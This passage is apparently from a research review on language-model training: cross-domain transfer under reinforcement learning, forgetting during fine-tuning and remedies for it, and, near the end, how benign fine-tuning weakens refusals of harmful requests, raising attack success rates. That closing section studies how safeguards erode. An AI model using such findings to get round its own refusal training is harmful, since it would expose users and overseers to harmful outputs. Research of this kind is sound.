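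Training on other domains raised scores on easy mathematics and code tests much more than on harder ones. Cheng and colleagues also compared a model trained on only the harder mathematics problems with one trained on the unfiltered set. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, was higher (21.7% against 15.8%), but its score on HumanEval, a test of simple programming, was lower (73.1% against 82.3%).

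These transfer results are probably slightly optimistic. Cheng and colleagues tested each model on 13 tasks every ten training steps and reported the checkpoint with the best average. The test domains therefore influenced model selection, much as they do under DomainBed's oracle rule.

### Problems generated on demand

Another weakness of fixed test sets is that a model may have seen the questions in pretraining. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *REASONING GYM* with more than 100 programs that generate new problems and check the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, on one category of problem and tested it on others.

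| Tested on | Before training | After training on another category |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% (algorithmic problems) |
| Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% (algorithmic problems) |
| Cognition | 11.6% | 24.9% (logic) |
| Graphs | 19.8% | 28.9% (logic) |
| ARC (patterns in grids) | 6.5% | 4.2% (algebra) |
| Games | 8.4% | 7.6% (logic) |

Algorithmic problems ask the model to follow a procedure, such as listing the numbers in a grid in spiral order. Training on them raised algebra scores by 29.1 points, one of the largest transfer effects in any of these studies. Stojanovski and colleagues conclude that skill at following procedures carries over to mathematics.

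Each result averages three runs, which is better than most of the studies here do. But the paper reports only 16 of the 29 possible pairings of a training category with a different test category, and 13 of those showed gains. If transfer was weaker in the missing pairings, typical transfer is lower than the table suggests.

Generating new problems rules out memorised answers, but the types of problem can still be familiar. The collection includes sudoku and knights-and-knaves puzzles, which people have discussed online for decades.

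### Leaving out one text game at a time

The studies described so far tested transfer from single domains. In *LatentGym*, Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026) ran a full leave-one-domain-out evaluation with four text games to test whether a model can learn to learn from experience. They used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The model plays ten rounds of a game in a row, and the rounds share a hidden pattern. In number guessing, for example, the secret numbers might all come from the same set of three. The weights don't change during the ten rounds, so the model can use the pattern only by spotting it in earlier rounds.

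The table shows the total reward over ten rounds, which is at most about 10. For the share recovered, 0% corresponds to the score before training.

| Game | Before training | Trained on the other three | Specialist | Trained on all four | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 2.97 | 3.57 | 6.28 | 7.92 | 18% |
| Hangman | 4.68 | 5.65 | 7.25 | 8.55 | 38% |
| Word ladder | 4.58 | 5.15 | 8.80 | 8.89 | 14% |
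| Secretary | 4.76 | 4.84 | 7.19 | 9.54 | 3% |

In word ladder, the player turns one word into another by changing a letter at a time. In secretary, the player sees 20 numbers one by one and has to stop at the largest. Mittal and colleagues emphasise that the left-out models beat the original model in all four games, by 14% on average, though the gain in secretary is too small to mean anything. On average, the left-out models recovered 18% of the gain made by the model trained on all four games. That model did far better in each game, so most of its skill depended on having practised that game.

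Mittal and colleagues also report that the model trained on all four games beat the specialists by 19% on average. Some of this positive transfer may come from an unequal comparison. Judging by the paper's lists of training patterns, the specialists in number guessing and hangman had practised only one of the two hidden patterns in the test, while the joint model had practised both. The secretary specialist had also practised both patterns and still lost to the joint model by a third, so the unequal comparison does not explain all of the transfer.

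It is also unclear whether the models trained with one game left out became better at spotting patterns across rounds or only better at playing text games one round at a time. Testing a model trained on single rounds of the same three games would distinguish the two. Mittal and colleagues trained a single-round model on all four games together, but not with one left out, and they leave controlling for single-round skill to future work.

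In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) found similarly weak transfer between five environments, in which agents shop on a website, search for answers, craft items, do household tasks or move around a grid. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights in one environment at a time. Success in that environment rose by 15 to 79 points, while the average change in the other four ranged from −3 to +7 points, depending on the model and the training environment. One model's success rate in the shopping task fell from 28.6% to 10.3% after it trained on the grid. The environments require different actions as well as different knowledge, which may be why transfer was much weaker than in mathematics.

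### What pretraining may already have taught

Yang et al. and Cheng et al. give the same explanation for their results. Pretraining data includes a lot of mathematics and science, they argue, so reinforcement learning on almost any domain can bring out those skills. It includes few logic puzzles, so the model has to learn to solve them from scratch. This is plausible, but neither group measured what was in the pretraining data. They inferred that logic puzzles were rare partly because training on other domains did not improve performance on them, which is the result they were trying to explain.

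Better evidence comes from training that teaches little or no mathematics. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) used Qwen3-4B-Base, the model from Yang and colleagues' study, and its larger 8-billion-weight version. Training on ordinary chat prompts, with a second network scoring the replies, improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics problems with checked answers. Training on mathematics transferred only weakly to chat.

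Reinforcement learning can improve a model's mathematics even when the rewards are random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points on MATH500 with correct rewards and 21.4 points with random ones. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so almost three-quarters of the gain did not depend on that information. Models from two other families, Llama and OLMo2, gained little or got worse.

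Another explanation for that result is that the Qwen model had memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, it reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, a newer competition. The review also mentions that GRPO's limit on the size of each update might explain the gains by favouring habits the model already has, but it leaves the question open.

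*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of the same memorisation in Qwen3-8B, a larger relative of the model tested by Yang and colleagues. They also tested mathematics on MATH500. Some of the 18 to 26 points may therefore be recall of problems the model had already read, as with CLIP and sketches.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) ran the experiment on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards produced small, unstable gains at best, and rewards for wrong answers made performance collapse. So reinforcement learning can improve a model's performance on problems it has not memorised, but the rewards have to be accurate.

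Cheng and colleagues tested for new skill differently, giving each model many attempts at a problem and counting it as solved if any attempt was right. On the 2024 AIME, the original 7-billion-weight model caught up with the trained one at 64 attempts, so training had made it reach answers more often that it could already reach. On zebra puzzles, which require combining clues to work out who owns what, the trained models solved puzzles that the original models did not solve even with many attempts. The researchers take this as a sign that training taught something new.

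### What a readable answer is worth

The zebra result may have a simpler explanation, since a model can fail every attempt because it never puts its answer where the checking program looks for it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a base model and one that had already learned to follow instructions. Before reinforcement learning, the base model scored 0.3% on zebra puzzles and the instructed model 31.5%. Reinforcement learning on programming problems, without any practice on puzzles, raised the base model to 31.2% and the instructed model by less than one point. The base model could probably already do much of the reasoning, and training on code taught it how to present an answer.

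The mathematics scores show a similar pattern. Training on knights-and-knaves puzzles raised the base model's MATH500 score from 56.4% to 68.4%, close to the instructed model's starting score of 69.0%. The transfer effect is large when measured from the base model's starting score and almost zero when measured from the instructed model's. Because the instructed model's extra training covered far more than formatting, the comparison cannot show how much of the 12-point gain came from formatting.

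A change in output format can also look like forgetting. After training on code, the base model's MATH500 score fell from 56.4% to 50.8%. Li and colleagues found that its outputs followed the rigid structure of the training data, which often stopped the checking program from extracting an answer. Training on a number game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, cut the base model's HumanEval score from 70.1% to 23.8%, while the instruction-tuned model lost only three points. The base model may have forgotten how to program, or it may have started writing programs in a form that the test could not run.

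Most of the studies took some precautions against this. Cheng and colleagues trained until the scores levelled off and used the same prompt throughout. Stojanovski and colleagues rewarded good formatting separately during training and left that reward out of their reported scores. But a program has to be able to read an answer before it can mark it correct, so even a score for accuracy alone includes the benefit of better formatting.

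### Two controls that would separate the explanations

Three explanations therefore remain for a gain in a left-out domain: the model learned an answer format, training brought out a skill the model already had, or the model learned a new skill from training on the other domains. Two extra training runs would distinguish between them.

For the first, the researchers would reward the model for any readable answer in the left-out domain's format, right or wrong. For the second, they would also remove the left-out domain from the pretraining text, pretrain a new model, and train it on the other domains as before.

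| Source of the gain | Gain from rewarding any readable answer | Gain without the domain in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Most of it | Little |
| Old skill | Little | Little |
| New skill from the other domains | Little | Most of it |

The second run removes the benefit of format as well as old skill, because a model that knows nothing about the domain will usually answer wrongly even in a readable format. Multiple-choice tests are an exception, so their floor should be the score from guessing. The results could also be a mixture, in which case the first run would show how much of the gain to subtract for format.

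The first run takes no more compute than the experiments researchers have already done. The second takes a great deal for a large model, since it means repeating the pretraining. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) made it feasible by pretraining its own models on artificial reasoning problems it had generated, so its researchers controlled everything the models had seen. Reinforcement learning reliably transferred skills to a new context only if pretraining had included some examples of that context, though a few were enough. If the same is true of larger models, removing most of a domain from the pretraining text would not make it unseen, because the few remaining examples could be enough for transfer.

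## Teaching a language model a new subject without losing the old ones

Reinforcement learning needs a program that can mark the model's answers, and in many subjects nobody can write one. Instead, a hospital or a law firm usually has a collection of good answers written by experts or by a stronger model. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, and supervised fine-tuning means doing so by having the model imitate such answers.

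Supervised fine-tuning teaches the new subject but can badly damage the old ones. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning lowered scores on general abilities by 33.2 percentage points on average. This matters even to developers who care only about the new subject, because one request often needs old and new skills together. One of the paper's tests adds a condition to mathematics problems, such as answering only in lowercase letters, so a model that has learned the mathematics but forgotten how to follow instructions fails.

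Researchers disagree about why models forget old subjects when they learn new ones. Some blame the demonstrations, which pull the model towards text it would not have written itself. Others think developers have trained too aggressively.

### Imitation and on-policy training

Supervised fine-tuning minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}}=-\sum_{t}\log \pi\big(y^*_t \mid x,\,y^*_{<t}\big),$$

where $x$ is the question, $y^*$ is the demonstration, and $\pi(\cdot)$ is the probability the model gives to the demonstration's next token after the tokens before it. The penalty is large wherever the demonstration contains a token the model considered unlikely, even if that token is a matter of style. Reinforcement learning minimises

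$$L_{\text{RL}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[A(x,y)\,\log\pi(y\mid x)\big],$$

where the model has written the answer $y$ itself and $A$ is a grade, such as GRPO's. An answer that the model would never write never gets a grade. Training can therefore only shift probability between things the model already does.

In *RL's Razor*, researchers at MIT measured how far fine-tuning moves a model's behaviour with the KL divergence,

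$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

which is zero if $p$ and $q$ give every answer the same probability. In one of their experiments, a small network looks at a handwritten digit and has to name any digit of the same parity, so for a 4 every even digit is correct. Suppose the original network gives "4" a probability of 60%, each other even digit 5%, and the odd digits 20% together. The closest correct behaviour drops the odd digits and scales up the rest, which gives "4" 75% and each other even digit 6.25%. Its divergence from the original network is ln(1/0.8) = 0.22. If the demonstrations instead always answer "8", the network ends up equally correct, but the divergence is ln(1/0.05) = 3.0. The researchers prove, for a simplified setting in which answers are just right or wrong, that on-policy training ends at the closest correct behaviour. Imitation ends wherever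 the demonstrations happen to be.

### The case against demonstrations

The same researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry and tool use (choosing the right software command for a request). They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between new and old skills that reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning could each reach. Scores on unrelated tests hardly changed as reinforcement learning improved the new skill, whereas they fell as supervised fine-tuning improved it, most steeply when the new skill was mathematics.

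The KL divergence on the new task predicted the forgetting on old ones. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit network, which had also learned to recognise clothing, and 71% in language models. The size of the weight changes explained at most 58% in the digit network. When the researchers trained the digit network on demonstrations drawn from the closest correct behaviour, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. So a developer can in principle train safely on demonstrations that resemble what the model would have written.

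Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *Retaining by Doing*, using demonstrations from a larger Llama model. They trained each model on one task and averaged the change on the others, including tests of mathematics and safety. This table gives the results in percentage points, where a negative loss is an improvement.

| New task | Model | Gain, supervised | Loss elsewhere, supervised | Gain, GRPO | Loss elsewhere, GRPO |
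|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Llama 3.1 8B | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Following instructions | Qwen2.5 7B | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| General knowledge | Llama 3.1 8B | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| General knowledge | Qwen2.5 7B | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Arithmetic game | Llama 3.1 8B | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Arithmetic game | Qwen2.5 7B | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

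Chen and colleagues explain the gap by the direction of the KL divergence. Supervised fine-tuning averages over the target's answers, so it penalises the model for missing anything the target does. Reinforcement learning averages over the model's own answers. They simulated both objectives using one bell curve for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the model was a single bell curve, it had to move from the old knowledge to the new task, and the supervised objective caused slightly less forgetting than the reinforcement learning objective (an overlap loss of 0.64 against 0.70). When the model had two bell curves, the supervised objective took probability away from the old one, for a loss of 0.12, while the reinforcement learning objective moved only the spare curve and left the old one largely intact. Applying this result to language models assumes that they are more like two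 curves than one. That seems reasonable, but a one-dimensional simulation cannot test it.

Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the KL account. They trained the model on the original model's correct answers to the training questions. By the argument in the digit example, these answers are the closest correct behaviour to what the model already does, so imitating them should cause little forgetting. The model still forgot much more than with reinforcement learning. It forgot little or nothing when it wrote new answers before each pass through the data. A likely reason is that repeated training on one fixed set of answers fits the model too closely to those exact sentences, and new answers correct this. If so, some of the forgetting comes from how hard the developer trains, regardless of who wrote the text.

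### Turning demonstrations into on-policy training

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to use demonstrations without imitating them word for word. Two of them had also worked on *RL's Razor*. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), uses the model as its own teacher:

1. The student, which sees only the question, writes an answer.
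2. The teacher is a copy of the same model that also sees the demonstration, along with a request to answer in its own words.
3. At each token of the student's answer, the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them.

The loss is

$$L_{\text{SDFT}}=\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y^*,\hat y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

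where $\hat y$ is the student's answer and $\pi_T$ is the teacher, whose weights are a running average of the student's. The method works only if the teacher is both right and similar to the original model. On the tool-use task, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model solved 42% of the problems alone and all of them with the relevant demonstration in view. Its KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after supervised fine-tuning.

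Shenfeld and colleagues then trained one model on tool use, science and medicine in sequence. With SDFT, the model kept each skill while learning the next, but with supervised fine-tuning, its performance on each skill dropped once the next task began. The model also learned facts better with SDFT. After training on questions about natural disasters in 2025, which could not have been in its pretraining data, it answered 98% of indirect questions correctly with SDFT and 80% with supervised fine-tuning.

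Imitation did the most harm when demonstrations were short. A reasoning model that writes long chains of thought scored 31.2% on medical questions. Supervised fine-tuning on answers alone shortened its reasoning and cut the score to 23.5%, while SDFT raised it to 43.7%. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) gives a theoretical account of this kind of damage, proving for a very simple classifier that fitting the style of demonstrations can shift old decisions even if every demonstration is correct.

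SDFT needs about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as much time. A 3-billion-weight model learned too poorly from the demonstration in its prompt to be a useful teacher, and did better with supervised fine-tuning. The method also works poorly for changing how a model writes, such as teaching it to reason step by step, because the teacher tends to write like the student.

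### The reply that developers chose the wrong settings

For each rival method, Shenfeld and colleagues tried several settings and reported the one with the best score on the new task. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that choosing settings this way causes much of the forgetting. The learning rate, a multiplier on every weight change, matters most. The batch size, the number of examples the algorithm averages over before each change, matters second most.

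In a rerun of the tool-use experiment with the same Qwen model, supervised fine-tuning with a high learning rate and large batches gave the better tool-use score but caused a lot of forgetting. With a lower rate and smaller batches, the model scored 1.03 points less on tool use, which is one question on the 97-question test, and 9.27 points more on a set of nine older abilities. The worst case in the table above, Llama training on general knowledge, was also rerun with different settings. This time supervised fine-tuning matched GRPO's gain and caused essentially no forgetting.

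Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate. It reduced forgetting, but the model still hadn't fully learned the new skill after ten passes through the data instead of two. They compared only two rates, one ten times the other. Joshi and colleagues tested more closely spaced rates and used smaller batches, which give the model more updates in the same number of passes, so it can learn the task in small steps.

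They propose choosing settings by the sum of two changes from the original model,

$$U=\Delta_{\text{new}}+\Delta_{\text{old}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{new}}$ is the gain on the new task and $\Delta_{\text{old}}$ is the average change on the old abilities, usually negative. Alternatively, a developer can fix a forgetting budget, say 2 points, and pick the largest gain within it. This table compares the sum rule with the usual rule, in points.

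| New task | Training | Gain, sum rule | Loss, sum rule | Gain, new task only | Loss, new task only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Supervised | 34.6 | 1.4 | 36.8 | 8.5 |
| Chemistry | SDFT | 37.0 | 3.2 | 38.3 | 6.4 |
| Tool use | Supervised | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.7 |
| Tool use | SDFT | 28.5 | 2.1 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | Supervised | 23.3 | 9.9 | 23.3 | 9.9 |
| Bar exam | SDFT | 26.7 | 5.4 | 26.8 | 8.5 |

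In chemistry, the usual rule gained an extra 2.2 points on chemistry but lost 7.1 points on everything else. SDFT also needed the sum rule, since the usual rule doubled its loss there. On tool use, both rules led to the same settings in the full search, so with only 97 questions, whether the usual rule goes wrong may be partly luck.

On the bar exam, though, SDFT gained 18.5 points with a budget of 3 points, while supervised fine-tuning gained only 7.3. Joshi and colleagues showed that in some subjects a developer can avoid most forgetting without on-policy training. Their results also suggest that on-policy training helps most in subjects where low learning rates are not enough.

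Their criticism also fits *RL's Razor* less well than the other two studies, because *RL's Razor* tried dozens of settings for each method and kept the best trade-offs, and supervised fine-tuning still did worse. The search may have missed the gentlest settings, or the smaller model may forget more easily.

Other evidence on the learning rate is mixed. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) trained a weak model to learn from a strong one, varying the learning rate separately from who wrote the training text. The learning rate determined how much the model forgot, although text the weak model wrote itself (on-policy text) did help it with harder versions of an arithmetic game. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found more forgetting at the lower of two learning rates when a 14-billion-weight base model learned mathematics from worked solutions. The model's score for following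 instructions fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at the higher rate. At one-fifth of that rate it fell to 40.5%, and the model also learned less mathematics. The model had never properly learned to follow instructions, and training at the lower rate may have left it halfway between two ways of answering.

### Tuning for skills that nobody is testing

The sum rule requires tests of the old skills, and running nine sets of tests for every combination of settings is expensive. Joshi and colleagues found that losses in different abilities tend to rise and fall together. Using the chemistry results, they picked three tests (general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests) that led to the same choice of settings as all nine. The same three then led to the right choice for tool use and the bar exam. They also describe a shortcut for supervised fine-tuning that tries four combinations of settings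 instead of 21:

1. Start with the smallest batch size and a middling learning rate.
2. If the old abilities have lost more than 2 points, try a lower rate. Otherwise, try a higher one.
3. Once the search has narrowed to a single rate, keep the combination with the highest $U$, and check whether a larger batch improves it.

The shortcut found the best combination for chemistry and tool use, and one 2.7 points short of it for the bar exam.

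A warning sign of forgetting that doesn't require tests on the old subjects would be better still. Joshi and colleagues tracked how far the weights moved and how well the model fitted the new data, but neither measure separated the runs with forgetting from those without it. They do not list KL divergence among the measures they tracked, so repeating their search with it would directly test the claim in *RL's Razor* that KL divergence is linked to forgetting. Chen and colleagues found that this link did not always hold in their experiments.

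A bigger weakness of the sum rule is that it uses an average. If one of nine abilities drops by 45 points and the others hold steady, the average falls by only 5. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, found such a collapse after reinforcement learning, which supposedly causes little forgetting. They trained image-capable Qwen models on single new tasks. The score on CountBenchQA, a counting test, fell by up to 67% of its original value, while science and reasoning scores rose in the same runs, so the average hardly moved. They recommend reporting the average change over the $k$ worst-hit tests for every $k$, starting with the single worst.

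They chose recent tasks that pretraining probably had not covered, which may be why they found more damage than earlier studies did.

How much a model forgets also depends on its teacher. In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model on-policy, meaning on the copy's own answers. With an 8-billion-weight Qwen model, the copy lost 4.1 points on general tests if the teacher had learned by imitation, and gained 0.8 if the teacher had learned by reinforcement learning. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning led to a loss of 2.8 points. Learning on-policy therefore did not keep the copy from inheriting a damaged teacher's losses.

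### Older remedies

Engineers were trying to prevent forgetting long before they fine-tuned language models. One well-known remedy is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2017. It makes a weight harder to change if the old tasks depend on it:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_i)^2 .$$

Here $\theta^*_i$ is the value of weight $i$ after training on the old subjects, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $F_i$ (the Fisher information) measures how strongly the predictions on those subjects change when that weight changes.

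The fruit network had learned weights of 3 and 3 from bags with one apple and one pear, and then trained on single apples priced at 4. Both weights matter equally to the old bags, so both have $F_i=1$. With $\lambda=1$, EWC compromises between the two domains, giving an apple weight of 3.5 and a pear weight of 3. The network then prices the apple at 3.5 instead of 4 and the old bag at 6.5 instead of 6, even though weights of 4 and 2 would get both right. EWC doesn't find those weights because it penalizes changes to each weight separately, so it doesn't account for a lower pear price offsetting a higher apple price. A penalty that covered pairs of weights would find 4 and 2, but for a model with 7 billion weights it would need a table of 49 billion billion numbers.

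$F_i$ describes the old task only for weights close to $\theta^*$, so it also goes out of date as training moves the weights away. Kumar and colleagues found that within about 120 steps, reinforcement learning had moved the weights outside the region where the formula is accurate.

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data, so developers don't have to decide which weights matter. But the store of old examples grows with every task, and most developers, unlike SIMA 2's, don't have the pretraining data of the model they are adapting.

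A third approach limits the form of the change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices beside it:

$$W=W_0+BA .$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns and $B$ and $A$ share an inner dimension (the rank) of 32, LoRA trains 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Engineers use LoRA mainly because it reduces the memory and compute needed for training. The evidence that it prevents forgetting is mixed.

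### Replay without stored data

A language model can write its own replay data, because it learned to imitate its pretraining text. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, add such text to fine-tuning with a penalty term:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{new}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{replay}},\qquad L_{\text{replay}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{original}}(x)\,\|\,p_{\theta}(x)\big).$$

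Here $x$ is text generated by a frozen copy of the original model, and $p_\theta$ is the model in training. The penalty is zero as long as the model's predictions on that text stay the same, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the penalty applies to changes.

In a small demonstration, Marek and colleagues trained a model with 2 million weights on four tasks with three-digit numbers, one after another: adding them, reversing the digits, sorting the digits, and adding modulo 1,000 (keeping only the last three digits of the sum). Without replay, the model's accuracy on each task collapsed as it learned the next. For replay, they froze a copy of the model before each new task and had it write examples of the earlier ones, so they didn't need to store any. With replay, the model learned all four tasks without forgetting any.

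They repeated this by teaching Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about 1 billion weights, to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. They gave the original model only the marker that opens a text, and it wrote passages resembling its pretraining data. With the KL penalty on these passages, the model learned Verilog and kept almost all of its general knowledge. The penalty worked equally well on text from another model's pretraining collection. But training on that other text without the penalty caused more forgetting than using no replay, perhaps because the model had to learn unfamiliar text as well as Verilog.

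Training at a low learning rate reduces forgetting but takes longer. Marek and colleagues found that at low rates, halving the rate roughly doubles the number of steps needed to reach the same skill. With replay, the model could train at a high rate and finish much sooner without the usual forgetting.

Kumar and colleagues go further and use sequences of random tokens. They record what the original model predicts after each token, then penalise the new model for predicting something different. The sequences contain no knowledge, but they let the algorithm check whether the model's behaviour has changed. Across three new tasks and three sizes of model, the largest loss on any test was between 0.1% and 9.1% with this method, while every rival method, including EWC, lost at least 36% on some test. According to their theory, random tokens protect against general drift, but skills close to the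 new subject still need real examples.

### When the model is full

Replay cannot help if the model has no spare capacity. A language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of information per weight. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million weights, enough to store perhaps 1.5 to 3 megabytes, on 100 billion tokens of text, or 17,000 per weight. They then trained it further on Spanish, with a KL penalty to protect its English. Its Spanish improved only when its English got worse, and changing $\lambda$ affected only how much English it lost for a given gain in Spanish. A model of the same size trained on 20 tokens per weight improved its Spanish and kept its English.

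The full model's loss comes as much from interference as from forgetting, since the small model could not do well in both languages even when trained on them together from the start. This could affect real products, because companies train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight to make them cheap to run.

Joshi and colleagues kept the same model and changed only the learning rate and batch size, and the forgetting mostly disappeared, so capacity does not explain their results. They found the same pattern in a model twice the size. Most of Marek and colleagues' own models had under 50 million weights, so it is still unknown how close today's large models are to their capacity.

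### Robots that needed three protections

Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, studied forgetting in a network with 7 billion weights that controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and typed instructions. The network learned a series of tasks one after another by reinforcement learning, using LoRA adapters and no protection against forgetting. On tasks about the position of objects, its success rate rose from 56.9% to 81.2%, and success on earlier tasks fell by an average of only 0.3 points as the network learned later ones. With EWC added, the final rate was 66.1%, because the penalty interfered with learning. With stored replay added, it was 80.2%, while joint training on all the tasks reached 85.8%. Three other task orders gave nearly the same result, unlike in the mathematics and science domains, where order mattered a great deal.

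They then removed one part of the recipe at a time.

| Version | Success on trained tasks at the end | Change from the start, in points | Loss on earlier tasks, in points | Success on untrained tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 81.2% | +24.3 | 0.3 | 57.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9% | −27.0 | 78.7 | 1.1% |
| Network with 12 million weights | 13.1% | −53.7 | 11.4 | 0.0% |
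| All weights trained, no LoRA | 7.3% | −49.6 | 40.9 | 0.0% |

Every version missing one of the three parts ended up worse than it started. The small network's loss of 11.4 points looks mild only because the network learned so little. It also lost all of its ability on untrained tasks.

Hu and colleagues suggest that larger networks forget less because two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost at right angles, so an update for one task rarely affects another. They measured how strongly each update pushed on weights that mattered to the old tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.02 for the large network and 0.16 for the small one.

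They explain LoRA's effect by saying that it spreads the changes evenly over the network's layers, while full training rewrites a few layers heavily. But by their own measure, full training also changed the weights about ten times as much in total. If they kept the same learning rate when they removed LoRA, that rate may have been too high for training every weight at once, as Joshi and colleagues would suspect. Repeating the version without LoRA, and the supervised one, at several lower rates would show whether the network needs all three protections.

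The result does not carry over directly to text. In Marek and colleagues' experiments, LoRA models learned less mathematics than fully trained ones and forgot more of their pretraining. *Retaining by Doing* reports that reinforcement learning on most tasks caused very little forgetting in ordinary language models.

### Repairing a model afterwards

These remedies all apply during fine-tuning, so they can't help someone who has only the finished model. *HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang et al., 2026) leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and attaches a small side network, about 0.13% of the model's size, that corrects the model's final calculations. A gate sets the amount of correction for each prompt. It should open for general questions and close for questions in the new subject, where the fine-tuned model already does well.

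Training a side network for every model would be slow, so Tang and colleagues trained a second network to generate the side networks. Its input is a record of how the fine-tuned model's internal activity differs from the original's on 150 general prompts. It can generate a side network for a model fine-tuned on a subject that was not in its own training. They tested this on Qwen and Llama models that had forgotten despite using LoRA. For three subjects left out of the second network's training, the repaired models recovered to 93.4% of the original models' average general score and kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' score in the new subject.

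The gate makes a single decision for each prompt, but some prompts need the old skill and the new one at once, such as a mathematics problem that must be answered in lowercase letters. Testing repaired models on such prompts would show whether the gate can open far enough to restore the old skill without losing the new one.

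## Restoring safety behaviour lost when a model is fine-tuned

Fine-tuning can also make a language model forget a behaviour. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Researchers measure this loss by the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. A repair is most useful if it transfers to fine-tuning domains that its designers never tried.

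### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. Attack success rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of them. Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions with answers, weakened refusals in every model trained on it, typically by about 20 points. Medical exam questions and school mathematics problems mostly did little damage, although the mathematics raised attack success by 23 to 35 points in one model.

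Some published medical models do much worse than that. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, tested models on 1,100 high-risk medical requests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them, one medical version of Llama 3.1 to 61.2%, and another to only 4.8%, so the label "medical" is a poor guide to safety. The damage may depend on whether the medical data resemble exam questions or general instructions, but Li and colleagues did not control the training data. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, also found lower safety scores after medical fine-tuning (4.50, down from 5.60 for the original 8-billion-weight Qwen model).

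Testing only the new skill would miss a loss of safety behaviour. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, fine-tuned a small multilingual model to summarise news. Its summaries improved, but the share of its Korean answers to harmful requests that an automatic judge flagged rose by 4.5 percentage points. Tests of other skills are a poor substitute for safety tests. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning two safety-trained Llama 3 models on just 100 Alpaca examples raised their attack success rates from 0% to 59.6% and 85.7%, while two other skills that the researchers had taught the models declined far less.

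A safety test in only one language can miss damage that fine-tuning does in another. When Nikkumbh and colleagues fine-tuned their model on harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese, the judge flagged 17.9% of its Korean answers to harmful requests, up from 5.2%, with no detectable change in English. The Korean rate rose just as much when they left Korean out of the training data.

Automatic judges can also overestimate a change. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team, who read answers without knowing which model had written them, confirmed the rise but found it only about 40% to 75% as large as the judge's estimate. The judge had also flagged more of the fine-tuned model's answers to harmless requests, so its ratings probably partly reflected a change in style.

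### What the model still recognises

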